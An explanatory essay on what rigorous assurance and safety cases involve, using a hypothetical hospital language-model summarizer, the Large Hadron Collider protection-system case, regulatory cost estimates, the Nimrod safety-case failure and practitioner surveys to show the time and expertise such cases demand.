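# The time and expertise that rigorous assurance cases require, and how they limit adoption

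## What is an assurance case, and what makes one rigorous?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context of use. The system may be a nuclear reactor, a medical pump or an AI model. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case, and its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Assurance cases are also commonly written for security, and *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) extends the method to fairness and explainability. A developer typically writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to deploy the system. An independent reviewer then examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to make the decision.

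Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) report in *Assurance 2.0* that many people see assurance as slow, costly and an obstacle to innovation. How fair this view is depends on how rigorous a case must be, because only a loose one can be written quickly and at little expense.

### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "all the planned tests are complete". The top claim is the one the developer wants others to accept. The author splits it into subclaims, and splits those again where necessary, until a piece of evidence can support each of the lowest ones directly. Evidence means test results, analyses, records or expert judgements. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence and subclaims to the claim above them. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument.

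Authors can write an assurance case as ordinary text, but most specialists draw it as a diagram, usually in one of two notations. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of practitioners, publishes GSN's current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The London firm Adelard developed the other notation and describes it in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*.

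| Element | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A "goal", drawn as a rectangle | A claim node |
| Argument | A "strategy", drawn as a parallelogram between a goal and the goals below it | An argument node, optional where readers will find the reasoning obvious |
| Evidence | A "solution", drawn as a circle that refers to a document | An evidence node with a summary and a link to the document |
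| Context | A separate element, joined by an arrow with a hollow head | Text inside the claim node |
| Defeater | A counter-claim or counter-evidence, joined by a dotted arrow; a cross marks it once the author has answered it | A defeater node, in the stricter variant that Bloomfield and Rushby propose |

The choice of notation matters little here because neither one ensures that an argument is sound. SCSC warns that a GSN diagram only documents what its author asserts.

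### A small case for a hospital tool

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that uses a language model to summarize incoming letters about patients in a few lines for ward staff. If a letter warns of a penicillin allergy and the summary omits it, a doctor who reads only the summary may prescribe penicillin.

The top claim is that the tool omits an allergy warning in at most 1 letter in 10,000. The context is version 4 of the tool, run with fixed settings on typed English letters that reach this hospital and contain at least one allergy warning. An omission means the summary does not name the substance. Three subclaims support the top claim.

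| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In the test, the tool omitted few enough warnings to support a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | The test log, with every letter, its summary and the verdict on it |
| The checking program that compared letters with summaries catches omissions | Two pharmacists' own verdicts on a sample of the letters, set beside the program's |
| The test matched daily use | A record of how staff drew the letters from the hospital's archive, and a record of the software version on the wards |

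The argument is that if the tool made few omissions in the test, the count of omissions is reliable, and the test resembled daily use, then the omission rate on the wards is at most 1 in 10,000. This holds only if nothing else could make the tool do worse on the wards than in the test. That condition is a side claim, and it needs support like any other claim.

The defeater is that the pharmacists validated the checking program on summaries from version 3, which copied allergy warnings word for word, while version 4 rephrases them. A program that spots missing sentences well may still judge paraphrases poorly, so the pharmacists' agreement with it no longer supports the second subclaim. To answer the defeater, the pharmacists have to repeat their check on summaries from version 4. If the program misses omissions, the hospital must fix it and repeat the count.

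### What a folder of test results lacks

The hospital could put all four documents from the table into a folder, all of them accurate, and still have no assurance case, because a reader would have to guess why a good test score should hold on the wards. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) likewise say that a safety case has to explain why its information is enough for the conclusion, which a collection of relevant facts or a checklist of good practices doesn't do. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

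Bloomfield and Rushby want every step of reasoning to be deductive in the end, meaning that the subclaims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. The hospital case therefore needs its side claim, because the three subclaims alone would only suggest the conclusion. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin instead and treats safety arguments as mostly inductive, meaning that they make their conclusion probable but cannot prove it. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Bloomfield and Rushby accept an inductive step where a deductive one seems impossible, provided that the author acknowledges the gap. Their deductive steps also start from premises that are themselves only plausible. The stricter rule moves the uncertainty out of the reasoning and into a side claim, where a reviewer can find it. It also creates work, because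 supporting the hospital's side claim means looking for every other way in which the wards might differ from the test.

The folder also has nowhere to record doubts. The author of a rigorous case looks for defeaters, writes them down and answers them. Philosophers distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater, like the hospital's, removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Hawkins gives an example from a simplified case for an insulin pump. The argument covers every hazard in the manufacturer's hazard log, but experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials, a hazard the log does not list. The manufacturer has to add it to the log and add a claim to the case, with its own evidence, that the pump keeps the risk of allergic reaction acceptably low.

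Bloomfield and Rushby offer a test for undercutting defeaters in particular. An assessor who asks only how probable a claim is, given the evidence, may well answer "high" out of general goodwill towards the system. The better question is whether the evidence can tell the claim apart from its negation. One measure of this, which they take from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares *p*, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, with *q*, the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

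$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

The pharmacists' agreement with the checking program over version 3 was about equally likely whether or not the program catches omissions in version 4's summaries. So *p* and *q* are nearly equal, the numerator is close to zero, and the agreement gives that claim almost no support. Suppose the pharmacists repeat the check on version 4, and close agreement has a probability of 0.9 if the program works and 0.1 if it does not. Close agreement would then raise the measure to 0.8. (These figures are made up, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer a rating of low, medium or high to a number.) In their example, which is much like the hospital's, somebody had validated a method for judging test results only against the previous version of a system whose requirements had since changed.

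No author can answer every conceivable doubt about an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby require authors to search thoroughly for doubts, leave no credible doubt that would change the conclusion, and examine and knowingly accept any that remain. Hawkins is more explicit about keeping the search manageable. He tells authors to concentrate on challenges that could seriously threaten the case and to ignore trivial ones. This is sensible advice, but following it requires someone who can tell which challenges are serious.

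The meaning of "at most 1 letter in 10,000" also depends on the context, including which letters are counted. If only one letter in ten contained an allergy warning, a rate of 1 in 10,000 among all letters would be 1 in 1,000 among letters with a warning. The hospital's case counts only letters with a warning, so its claim is more demanding than the same rate among all letters. The case also excludes handwritten letters, so somebody has to keep those away from the tool or make a separate case for them. Test reports often omit such limits because the testers took them for granted.

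Finally, someone who took no part in writing the case has to review it, either from elsewhere in the same organisation or from outside it. Hawkins values such reviewers mainly because they bring counter-evidence from other places and notice assumptions that the authors never wrote down. For example, a pharmacist from another hospital might know that the same tool tends to drop warnings from tables. Hawkins also wants authors to do some of the criticism themselves. He thinks they usually leave it all to reviewers at present, which encourages them to look only for support.

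A document can be called a safety case and still fail on most of these points. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, one of which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers, and he concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. Hawkins, who recounts the episode, takes it as evidence that safety cases matter if people do them well. It also shows that an organisation can pay for a safety case and get very little from it.

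### Where the practice came from

Accidents drove the adoption of safety cases. Hawkins names three in Britain: the reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974, and the destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which killed 167 people. Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, a consultancy's short history, traces the nuclear practice to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 and its wider spread to Flixborough and the 1976 accident at Seveso in Italy. Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha made 106 recommendations. The first, according to Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations made this a legal requirement in 1992.

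The duty was part of a larger change in British regulation. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, describe a move away from detailed technical rules and towards goals that the regulator sets and the operator has to show it has met. This gave companies more freedom but also more to explain. Cullen thought the explanation should serve the operator first and the regulator second. The explicit argument was a later refinement of the method. Bloomfield and Rushby date the first safety cases that required an explicit argument to the 1970s, and the practice of organising the argument around claims to the 1990s.

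Sujan and colleagues reviewed six British industries that use safety cases: nuclear power, petrochemicals, railways, civil aviation, defence and, more recently, car-making. Health care has partly adopted them. *Changing the patient safety mindset* (Sujan and Habli, 2023) reports that makers of health software for the National Health Service in England have had to submit clinical safety cases since 2013. The supplier of a real letter tool would therefore probably have to write one. Wide use does not prove that safety cases work, and Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether they do, although most practitioners consider them effective.

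The proposal to use assurance cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, dates largely from 2024. Buhl and colleagues noted that year that academics, governments and developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were interested, and sketched what a case might look like. In the sketch, they treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They then argue that the system lacks the capabilities to do such harm. They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that the argument would be sufficient. Unlike the omitted warnings in the hospital example, catastrophes at that rate are too rare to count.

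### The stages of the work

Writing an assurance case and keeping it valid involves five kinds of work, which overlap a good deal. Hawkins, for example, has authors challenge the argument after each new level of subclaims, before they add the next.

1. Learning the system. The author has to find out what the system does, who uses it and how it can fail. Even the top level of Hawkins's pump case draws on a design document, a user's guide, treatment guidelines and a hazard log. For the letter tool, the author would need to know how letters arrive, and whether doctors ever open the original once they have the summary.

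2. Arguing. The usual procedure is a six-step method by Tim Kelly of the University of York. The author states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, defines the terms of the strategy and writes the subclaims that follow from it. These steps repeat for each subclaim until the author can point to evidence, which is the sixth step. The search for defeaters belongs here too. So does the decision how to deal with each one: rebut it, change the system or the argument, add support, or plan to monitor the system in use.

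3. Gathering evidence. The hospital has to assemble the letters, run the test and pay two pharmacists to read. How many letters it needs is a statistical question with an uncomfortable answer. Defeaters send people back to this stage, as the change from version 3 to version 4 did.

4. Reviewing. Independent reviewers read the argument, check the evidence beneath it and raise defeaters of their own, and the authors respond. Hawkins recommends reviews at several milestones, since a flaw that comes to light late in a project is expensive to fix.

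5. Updating. A change to the system or to its use can invalidate a case that was sound when its authors finished it, and so can new counter-evidence. Makers of conventional equipment can often hold a design fixed between certifications. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that organisations which build on another company's language model may not have that option, because the supplier can change the model without telling them. If the letter tool's supplier did so, the hospital's test log and its pharmacists' verdicts would describe software that the wards no longer use.

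## How much time does an assurance case take?

Organisations rarely publish how long their assurance cases took to write. Many keep the cases themselves confidential, and researchers who propose new methods usually try them on small examples. *SmartGSN* (Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues, 2024) calls manual work on a case tedious and time-consuming and mentions documents of several hundred pages, but doesn't say how many hours the work takes.

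Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) are an exception. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, they counted the workdays it took to write a case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN in Geneva. To their knowledge, it is the only public case with more than 100 nodes (the separate elements of the diagram) that safety specialists helped write and system experts then reviewed.

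### The Large Hadron Collider case

The collider sends two beams of particles in opposite directions around rings 27 kilometres long. Viger and colleagues liken the force of a single beam to an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a beam that leaves its path can wreck equipment. The protection system monitors the machine and, when something goes wrong, has 400 microseconds to divert the beams into a large block of graphite. Engineers call this dumping the beam. The case's top claim is that the protection system prevents damage from such beam losses. Four subclaims support it, one for each main subsystem.

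Four people wrote the case. Three were engineers at Critical Systems Labs, a Vancouver firm that specialises in assurance cases, and had more than 25 years of experience in the work between them. The fourth was a doctoral student who had researched the subject for four years. The firm also knew the machine, because it had audited parts of the protection system for CERN between 2009 and 2012.

They used Eliminative Argumentation, an extension of GSN that includes defeaters in the diagram. The author states a claim and then lists reasons it might fail, each beginning with "unless". Further claims and evidence have to eliminate each doubt, and any that survive stay in the diagram as residual risks. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the software company BlackBerry QNX's account of using the method, describes how the company reverses its engineers' job by asking them to argue that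 the system is unsafe.

One claim in the collider case is that a particular subsystem passes on a request to dump the beam in less than 100 microseconds. The authors listed four ways this could fail. One was that damage to the signal loop might block the request. They answered that the collider has more than one such loop, and that a damaged loop triggers a dump anyway. The loop carries a constant signal in normal conditions, and the dumping system treats the loss of that signal as a request.

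The work took about three months. The authors spent two weeks collecting and studying eight papers and four technical reports, all public. They then wrote for seven weeks, mostly in parallel, and met twice a week for about two hours to look for places where one branch of the argument depended on another. Five other engineers then spent two weeks reviewing the result for consistency and quality.

| Person | Work | Workdays |
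|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer A | Writing the case | 28.0 |
| Junior engineer B | Writing the case | 28.0 |
| Senior engineer, full time | Writing the case | 31.4 |
| Senior engineer, part time | Review, verification and validation | 4.5 |
| Total | | 91.9 |

The finished case has 506 nodes, a size the firm's engineers consider medium. (Millet, Diemert and colleagues counted 509 in an earlier report on the same case.) The nodes include 146 claims, 105 defeaters and 70 pieces of evidence. Another 88 explain the reasoning or its context, and the remaining 97 mark a branch as complete, undeveloped or a residual risk.

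The pace was therefore about 5.5 nodes a workday. Many nodes are a single sentence, but the authors made 2,543 additions, edits and deletions to arrive at the final 506 nodes, or about five changes per node. Some of the rework was due to inconsistent wording. Early drafts used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same transfer of information between subsystems, and reviewers could not tell whether the difference mattered. The authors had to agree on a vocabulary and revise the case to match.

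### What the work found

Viger and colleagues sorted their 105 defeaters by how well the public documents dealt with each one. Three senior CERN experts then checked the list, edited the case directly and gave reasons to move 27 defeaters to a different category. After this review, 94 defeaters had at least a partial answer. (The paper reports 95, but its categories add up to 94.) Of the rest, one was irrelevant, and the public documents did not deal with the other ten in any detail. Seven of those ten were risks for which Viger and colleagues could find no mitigation, and three were hazards that the documents did not explore.

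These ten defeaters are the main result of the 92 days, but their importance is easy to overstate. The authors had seen only public documents, while CERN's engineers have their own records and long experience of the machine. Before the review, the authors had put 15 defeaters in these two categories, and the CERN experts could answer five of them. A gap in the public documents is different from a danger that nobody at CERN had thought of, though such a gap may still be worth finding, especially when the people who know the answer are about to retire.

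Viger and colleagues also checked the accuracy of their search for defeaters against the judgement of the CERN experts. They had called 102 defeaters relevant and dismissed three. The experts agreed that all 102 were relevant, which gives a precision of 100%. The experts also identified six relevant defeaters that the authors had missed, which gives a recall of 94% (102 of 108). Two of the six were among the three that the authors had dismissed, three were nodes that they had written as claims, and one was new.

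$$\text{precision} = \frac{102}{102 + 0} = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{102}{102 + 6} \approx 0.94$$

The 6 is the weak point because it counts only the doubts that the reviewers named, and leaves out any that neither the authors nor the three experts thought of. If there were 20 of these, the true recall would be 102 out of 128, or about 0.80. Nobody can know the real number, but the review method probably kept the 6 low. The experts started from the authors' finished case and list, and it is easier to confirm what is on a list than to notice what is missing. Asking the experts for their own list of doubts before they saw the authors' list would have been a harder test.

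The perfect precision is also partly due to the source material. Most of the defeaters came from documents containing information from CERN's own experts, so those experts were unlikely to call the defeaters irrelevant. Viger and colleagues expect both figures to be lower for a system that is less mature or less well documented.

### Was the cost really negligible?

Viger and colleagues conclude that the time and cost of the case were negligible compared with those of the system. The collider took about ten years and 4.4 billion dollars to build. They estimate that the protection system accounted for about 5% of the cost, or roughly 200 million dollars.

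They put no price on the case itself, but a daily rate from other work gives a rough one. *The cost of keeping tenants and leaseholders safe*, a table of building-safety costs from the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, includes an estimate of 33.5 days and £16,000 for one kind of application that developers of high-rise buildings have to make. The application is not a safety case, but the estimate implies a rate of just under £480 a day. At that rate, 91.9 days would cost about £44,000. Specialist engineers may well charge more, but even at four times the rate, the case would have cost roughly a thousandth as much as the protection system.

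The word is accurate for the collider, but partly because particle accelerators are so expensive. If the hospital in the earlier example pays £50,000 a year for its letter-summarizing tool, a £44,000 assurance case would nearly double its first-year bill. A case for such a tool should be smaller than the collider's, but its cost would still be noticeable. The comparison with ten years of construction is even less useful, because it sets days of labour against calendar time, and many people worked on the collider during those years.

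Several conditions also kept the total down to 92 days, most importantly that the evidence already existed. The authors cited what CERN had published and ran no tests of their own. When the documents left a doubt unresolved, the authors recorded it as a residual risk and moved on. A developer who needs approval for a new system has less freedom to leave doubts unresolved, and must produce the evidence and later renew it.

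The authors were also about as well prepared as anyone could be, because they knew the method and the software, and their firm had worked on this machine. The firm sells this kind of work, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but it has published the whole case for others to inspect.

The case was also limited in scope. The protection system guards against two main hazards, beam losses and the sudden failure of superconducting magnets, but the case covers only beam losses. It treats the system as four main components, which the authors acknowledge is a simplification. Fifteen nodes mark undeveloped parts of the argument. The collider was already running, so the decision to switch it on did not depend on this case.

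The table of workdays may also leave people out. It shows only 4.5 days of review, by one senior engineer, although five additional engineers reviewed the case over two weeks. If all five had worked on it full time, they would have added 50 days, bringing the total to about 142. They probably spent much less time, but are unlikely to have spent none. The table also omits the time CERN's three experts spent reading and editing the case and attending meetings. Viger and colleagues describe four people each writing one branch of the argument, but the table lists writing time for only three. The total of 91.9 days is therefore best treated as a minimum for this case.

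The total may also be too high for other projects. It includes the time that the authors spent learning how the protection system works, and its own engineers would have needed less. Writing a case during development, as is usual, may also be easier in some respects than writing it afterward. Viger and colleagues note that developers who write as they go can record their reasons while they still remember them, and can use the argument to improve the design. But they also have to update the case as the design changes. The study followed only one case, so it can't show which effect is larger.

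### The same work in a small team

A team of five with six months to prepare a new product would have about 630 workdays, at 21 workdays a month each. An assurance case that took 92 of those days would use about 15% of the team's labour. Another 50 days for reviewers would raise the share to about 23%.

The percentages don't show how the work falls on individuals, and whether it is negligible depends heavily on the organization. In the collider study, three people did nearly all the writing, each spending 28 to 31 days on it. In a team of five, that would take most of the team away from other work for about six weeks. If only one member knew how to write an assurance case, the 92 days of work would occupy that person for more than four of the six months. A company of 500 people has about 63,000 workdays in the same period, so the same case would use around 0.15% of them.

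The time also depends on the size of the case. Diemert and Joyce, who co-wrote the collider study, had earlier used Eliminative Argumentation on seven industrial systems. Viger and colleagues report that the four cases for cars had 149, 257, 484 and 513 nodes, the two for railways had 40 and 95, and the one for an industrial control system had 14. At the collider study's pace of 5.5 nodes a day, the smallest case would take less than three days, the median one (149 nodes) about 27 days and the largest about 93.

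These are rough guesses, because the pace is unlikely to stay the same across cases of different sizes. Even a very small case requires its writer to learn how the system works, which adds to the time per node. In a large case, more branches depend on one another. The people who wrote the collider case found six places where one branch needed support from another, and they needed joint meetings to find them because no single person understood all the subsystems well enough.

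### What compulsory safety cases cost

Governments that require safety cases have to estimate the cost to industry. Their estimates are far larger than the figure for the collider, mainly because they cover far more than writing the safety case.

The most informative estimate comes from *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The regulations followed the Piper Alpha disaster. Researchers at Aberdeen University asked 21 oil and drilling companies what they had spent and scaled up the answers to the whole industry. They estimated that the regulations accounted for between £1,189 million and £1,355 million of spending up to the end of 1995. HSE's economists had predicted between £1,228 million and £2,048 million for the same period.

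This spending includes physical improvements to oil platforms as well as the preparation of documents. If work on a safety case reveals that an escape route needs better fire protection, the survey includes the cost of installing it. The regulations did cause that cost, but it would be misleading to count it as the cost of writing an assurance case. The companies also found it hard to separate this spending from what they would have spent after Piper Alpha anyway. They left out some senior managers' time, which HSE thought might add about £50 million to the safety case share.

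HSE expected the rules to cost between £1.55 billion and £2.4 billion over the 15 years to 2006 and to bring benefits worth between £2.6 billion and £4.6 billion, mostly from fewer non-catastrophic accidents. Managers generally supported the idea of safety cases, but many complained about the paperwork. One objected to writing a separate case for each of several installations, some of which had identical designs.

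RPC's *Implementation of Directive 2013/30/EU on the safety of oil and gas operations* (2015), an opinion by the committee that checks the British government's cost estimates, gives a net cost to business of £17.09 million a year. This figure is broader still, because it covers a whole package of European offshore rules, of which safety cases were one part.

More recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, the British government required safety cases for residential buildings in England that are at least seven storeys or 18 metres tall. DLUHC's *Affirmative and negative Regulations under Part 4 of the Building Safety Act* (2023), the housing ministry's cost assessment, estimates that the rules for occupied buildings will cost £2.18 billion over 15 years, with a range of £1.59 billion to £3.27 billion. Besides the safety cases, this covers detailed digital records of each building, arrangements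 for consulting residents and handling their complaints, and the regulator's own work. DLUHC acknowledges that these duties overlap, so it is debatable which of them a given cost belongs to.

Review also takes time, and regulators may charge for it. HSE charges offshore companies for the time it spends assessing their safety cases, according to its *Cost recovery for offshore activities*. The companies must also respond to what the assessors find. HSE's interim evaluation reports that, by the end of March 1995, HSE had raised 13 problems that a company had to resolve before HSE would accept its case, and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance.

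DLUHC's *Update to Part 4 of the Building Safety Bill's Regulatory Impact Assessment* assumed that an inspection of a high-rise building would take the regulator between 1 and 30 hours, and that each building would need a new assessment at least every five years. The ministry chose the range of hours before the regulator had begun any inspections.

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a comparable count of hours for a safety case or for a risk report, which describes the risks a developer has found but doesn't have to show that the system is safe enough. Developers can use the collider study to estimate roughly how long experienced people need to write and organise an argument of about 500 nodes, but not how long the testing would take, because CERN had already done that work.

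## What must its authors and reviewers know?

Experienced people needed 92 workdays for the collider case. A team without their background would probably take longer, or it might finish quickly but miss the main danger. Hawkins's proposed method gives a good idea of what the work demands, because he applies each step to his insulin pump example and shows the decisions an author has to make.

### From the first claim to the last doubt

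The author first has to write a claim that somebody could show to be false. Hawkins starts with "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", which is too vague to test, so he ties each vague term to a document. "Infusion pump" means the one in the design document, as the manufacturer ships it to wholesalers. "Routine use" means use that follows the user's guide, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the manufacturer has reduced the risk from every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. Under this British standard, a company may stop only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The hard part is noticing that "routine" needs a definition, especially for someone who has worked on the pump for years and already knows what routine use is.

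A hazard is a potential source of harm, and finding hazards takes both a systematic search and knowledge of the system in use. The pump's hazard log starts with low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. For the hospital's letter tool, an engineer would soon think of omitted allergy warnings. A ward nurse might add that a correct summary could end up in the wrong record because two patients have the same surname. A pharmacist might point out that an invented allergy in a summary can deny a patient the best antibiotic.

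The author then has to split the top claim without leaving gaps. Hawkins splits it by hazard, with one subclaim for each entry in the hazard log. This works only if the log is complete, so he adds a separate argument that it is, covering how the hazards were searched for, how experienced the searchers were and how the log was reviewed afterwards. Other splits leave gaps that are harder to see. For example, an author can divide a system into parts and show that each part is safe, but overlook interactions between them.

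Authors also need the skill to decide what to leave out. Hawkins includes a statement in the main argument only if it concerns the chain of causes that leads to a hazard. The qualifications of the engineers who wrote the pump's design document matter too, but they belong in a separate argument about how far to trust that document. He writes that most authors mix the two, which produces long arguments in which readers struggle to find how the manufacturer controls the risk.

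Judging evidence requires understanding how it was produced, and even the hospital's small case requires knowledge from more than one profession. A pharmacist can decide whether "came out in a rash on penicillin" counts as an allergy warning. A statistician can tell the hospital how to sample the letters. Someone who knows language models would ask whether the supplier's "version 4" always refers to the same model.

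Defeaters require other knowledge as well. At the first level of the pump case alone, Hawkins raises four doubts besides the missing allergy hazard. The factory may build a pump that differs from the design document, a user may modify the pump, a hospital may use it in a way that nobody planned, and the search for hazards may have been poor. The manufacturer can settle the doubt about modification before release, with tests that show the pumps are tamper-proof. Settling the doubt about hospital use requires training records and audit reports, which will not exist until patients are using the pump. An author with no experience of hospital wards might not think to ask for them.

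Authors must also want to find such doubts. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that people who begin with the conclusion that a system is safe look for evidence that supports it and tend to ignore the rest. Hawkins builds his method around this criticism.

### Fallacies in published safety cases

Authors who lack these skills can still produce an argument that looks complete. In the mid-2000s, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues checked how often real safety cases contain faulty reasoning for their paper *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They found eight public cases and chose three that readers without expert knowledge could follow. One supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, and another covered a radioactive waste store in Switzerland's Opalinus Clay rock formation. The third was a preliminary study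 for a single safety case covering European air traffic control. Two of the researchers read each case independently, marked every passage where the reasoning seemed faulty, and then agreed on a joint list.

The list has 29 fallacies from nine pages of GSN in the aircraft-spacing case, 14 from two pages of GSN in the air traffic control case, and 2 from 22 pages of ordinary text in the waste-store case. Using a formal notation evidently did not prevent fallacies in the first two cases.

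One claim in the aircraft-spacing case is that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. Three of its four premises state only that somebody has specified some aspect of the training, but a fully specified programme can still teach the wrong things. The air traffic study argued that European airspace is safe if each region is safe, but did not consider aircraft that controllers hand over from one region to the next.

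These counts should be read cautiously, because 15 of the 29 are the same inference repeated throughout the case, and both air traffic cases were preliminary. A reader from outside the field may also see a gap where an expert would find the step obvious. The results show that faulty reasoning survives in cases that their owners were willing to publish, but not that any of the three systems was unsafe, since Greenwell and colleagues judged only the form of the arguments.

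The researchers combined their findings with five general catalogues of fallacies to compile a list of 33 that are likely to occur in safety arguments. They wrote it for safety professionals without training in logic, and grouped the fallacies by the type of argument they appear in, so that readers do not need to know in advance what is wrong. They left out wishful thinking because authors are very unlikely to put it in writing.

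One fallacy on the list, arguing from ignorance, would be easy to commit in the hospital. The author would commit it by concluding that the letter tool hardly ever omits an allergy warning because no doctor has reported an omission in six months of use. A doctor who reads only the summary cannot notice what is missing from it, so reports would be nearly as scarce if the tool dropped one warning in a hundred. The absence of reports is useful evidence only if somebody has checked properly, for example a pharmacist who compared a large sample of summaries with the original letters each month.

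Greenwell and colleagues allow an author to cite a lack of counter-evidence if it follows a sufficiently exhaustive search. How much searching is sufficient remains a matter of judgement. One of their two reviewers initially marked a passage in the waste-store case as arguing from ignorance, but both later agreed that the reasoning was sound.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in the lower fuselage of the Nimrod XV230 and caught fire. The crew could not reach the fire, that part of the aircraft had no automatic extinguishing system, and all 14 people on board died. A lack of time or money does not explain why the aircraft's safety case was so poor. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the official inquiry's finding that the case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. That cost is about nine times the rough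 estimate for the collider case, even before adjusting for inflation.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). The people who flew and repaired the aircraft were not involved. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that nobody at the fleet's base took part and very few people there knew the case existed. The case did not properly resolve 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, but it was signed off as complete during a PowerPoint session.

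According to the inquiry, those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption is close to the wishful thinking that Greenwell and colleagues thought nobody would write down, and it discourages people from looking for defeaters. The record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s without causing alarm, and most of the 30 years came when the aircraft were younger and before the air force began using the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s.

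Better-trained authors might not have been enough. Haddon-Cave also blames budget cuts and a major reorganisation at the ministry, and describes consultants who padded documents to justify their invoices. But his remedy mostly concerns who has the knowledge. He wanted the armed forces to write their own cases, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", because the term "safety case" makes it easy to assume safety.

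The collider case suggests that outsiders can do good work if people who know the system then correct their mistakes. On the Nimrod, the people who could have corrected the document never saw it.

The inquiry, quoted by Hawkins, also found that the purpose of safety cases was clear but that the military had given their authors little practical guidance on how to construct one.

### What practitioners find difficult

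People who write and assess assurance cases still described the shortage of know-how as a problem in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018). The team invited 39 practitioners and six academics to an interview. The nine who accepted were two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from an American federal agency that certifies products, and two university researchers, with between 6 and 25 years in the field. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes, a third applied the same themes independently, and the team dropped any theme on which they did not agree well enough.

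The participants named seven difficulties and then rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. In descending order of importance, these were:

1. finding one's way around a large case
2. keeping the case up to date as the software changes
3. the special skills needed to write one
4. the complexity of the system
5. uncertainty, and how far to trust the argument
6. the freedom that the method gives manufacturers to overlook things
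7. incomplete information

All seven averaged more than 3. The participants found the diagrams easy to read, but thought that writing a convincing and well-structured argument takes considerable experience. Newcomers struggle to get that experience because they have few real examples to learn from.

The order of the list means little with only nine people, and it may reflect fewer. The averages that Cheng and colleagues print for the benefits of assurance cases, such as 3.86 and 3.14, are possible with seven answers but not with nine. The researchers also recruited through personal contacts and safety conferences, where they were unlikely to meet anyone who had tried assurance cases and given up. The interviews are evidence that experienced people find the writing hard, but weaker evidence that it is harder than anything else.

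### Why review takes as much skill as writing

A reviewer needs most of the author's skills and usually knows the system less well. According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as reviewers, authors tend to leave out context because they assume the reviewer knows what they know. The reviewer then often has to extract the argument from a very long document, and may comment on its presentation because the substance is too hard to work out.

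The review procedure in the GSN standard, which Tim Kelly devised, has four stages. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that the notation is used correctly, checks that the argument is stated fully enough to judge, and then tries to defeat it. A reviewer with little knowledge of the system can do a fair amount of the first three stages and write a respectable report. In the last stage, a reviewer who knew the aircraft might have asked why part of the Nimrod's fuselage had hot pipes, fuel and no fire suppression.

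Haddon-Cave cites a former railway inspector's evidence to the inquiry into the train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. The inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails, perhaps partly for lack of skill, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Regulators have no formula for deciding this. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors guidance on what a safety case should contain but leaves them to judge whether it is adequate.

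Skilled people also disagree, as the two reviewers in the fallacy study did. In the table, the number that both reviewers found is calculated from the other figures, and the waste-store count excludes the passage they later accepted.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Joint list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft spacing | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
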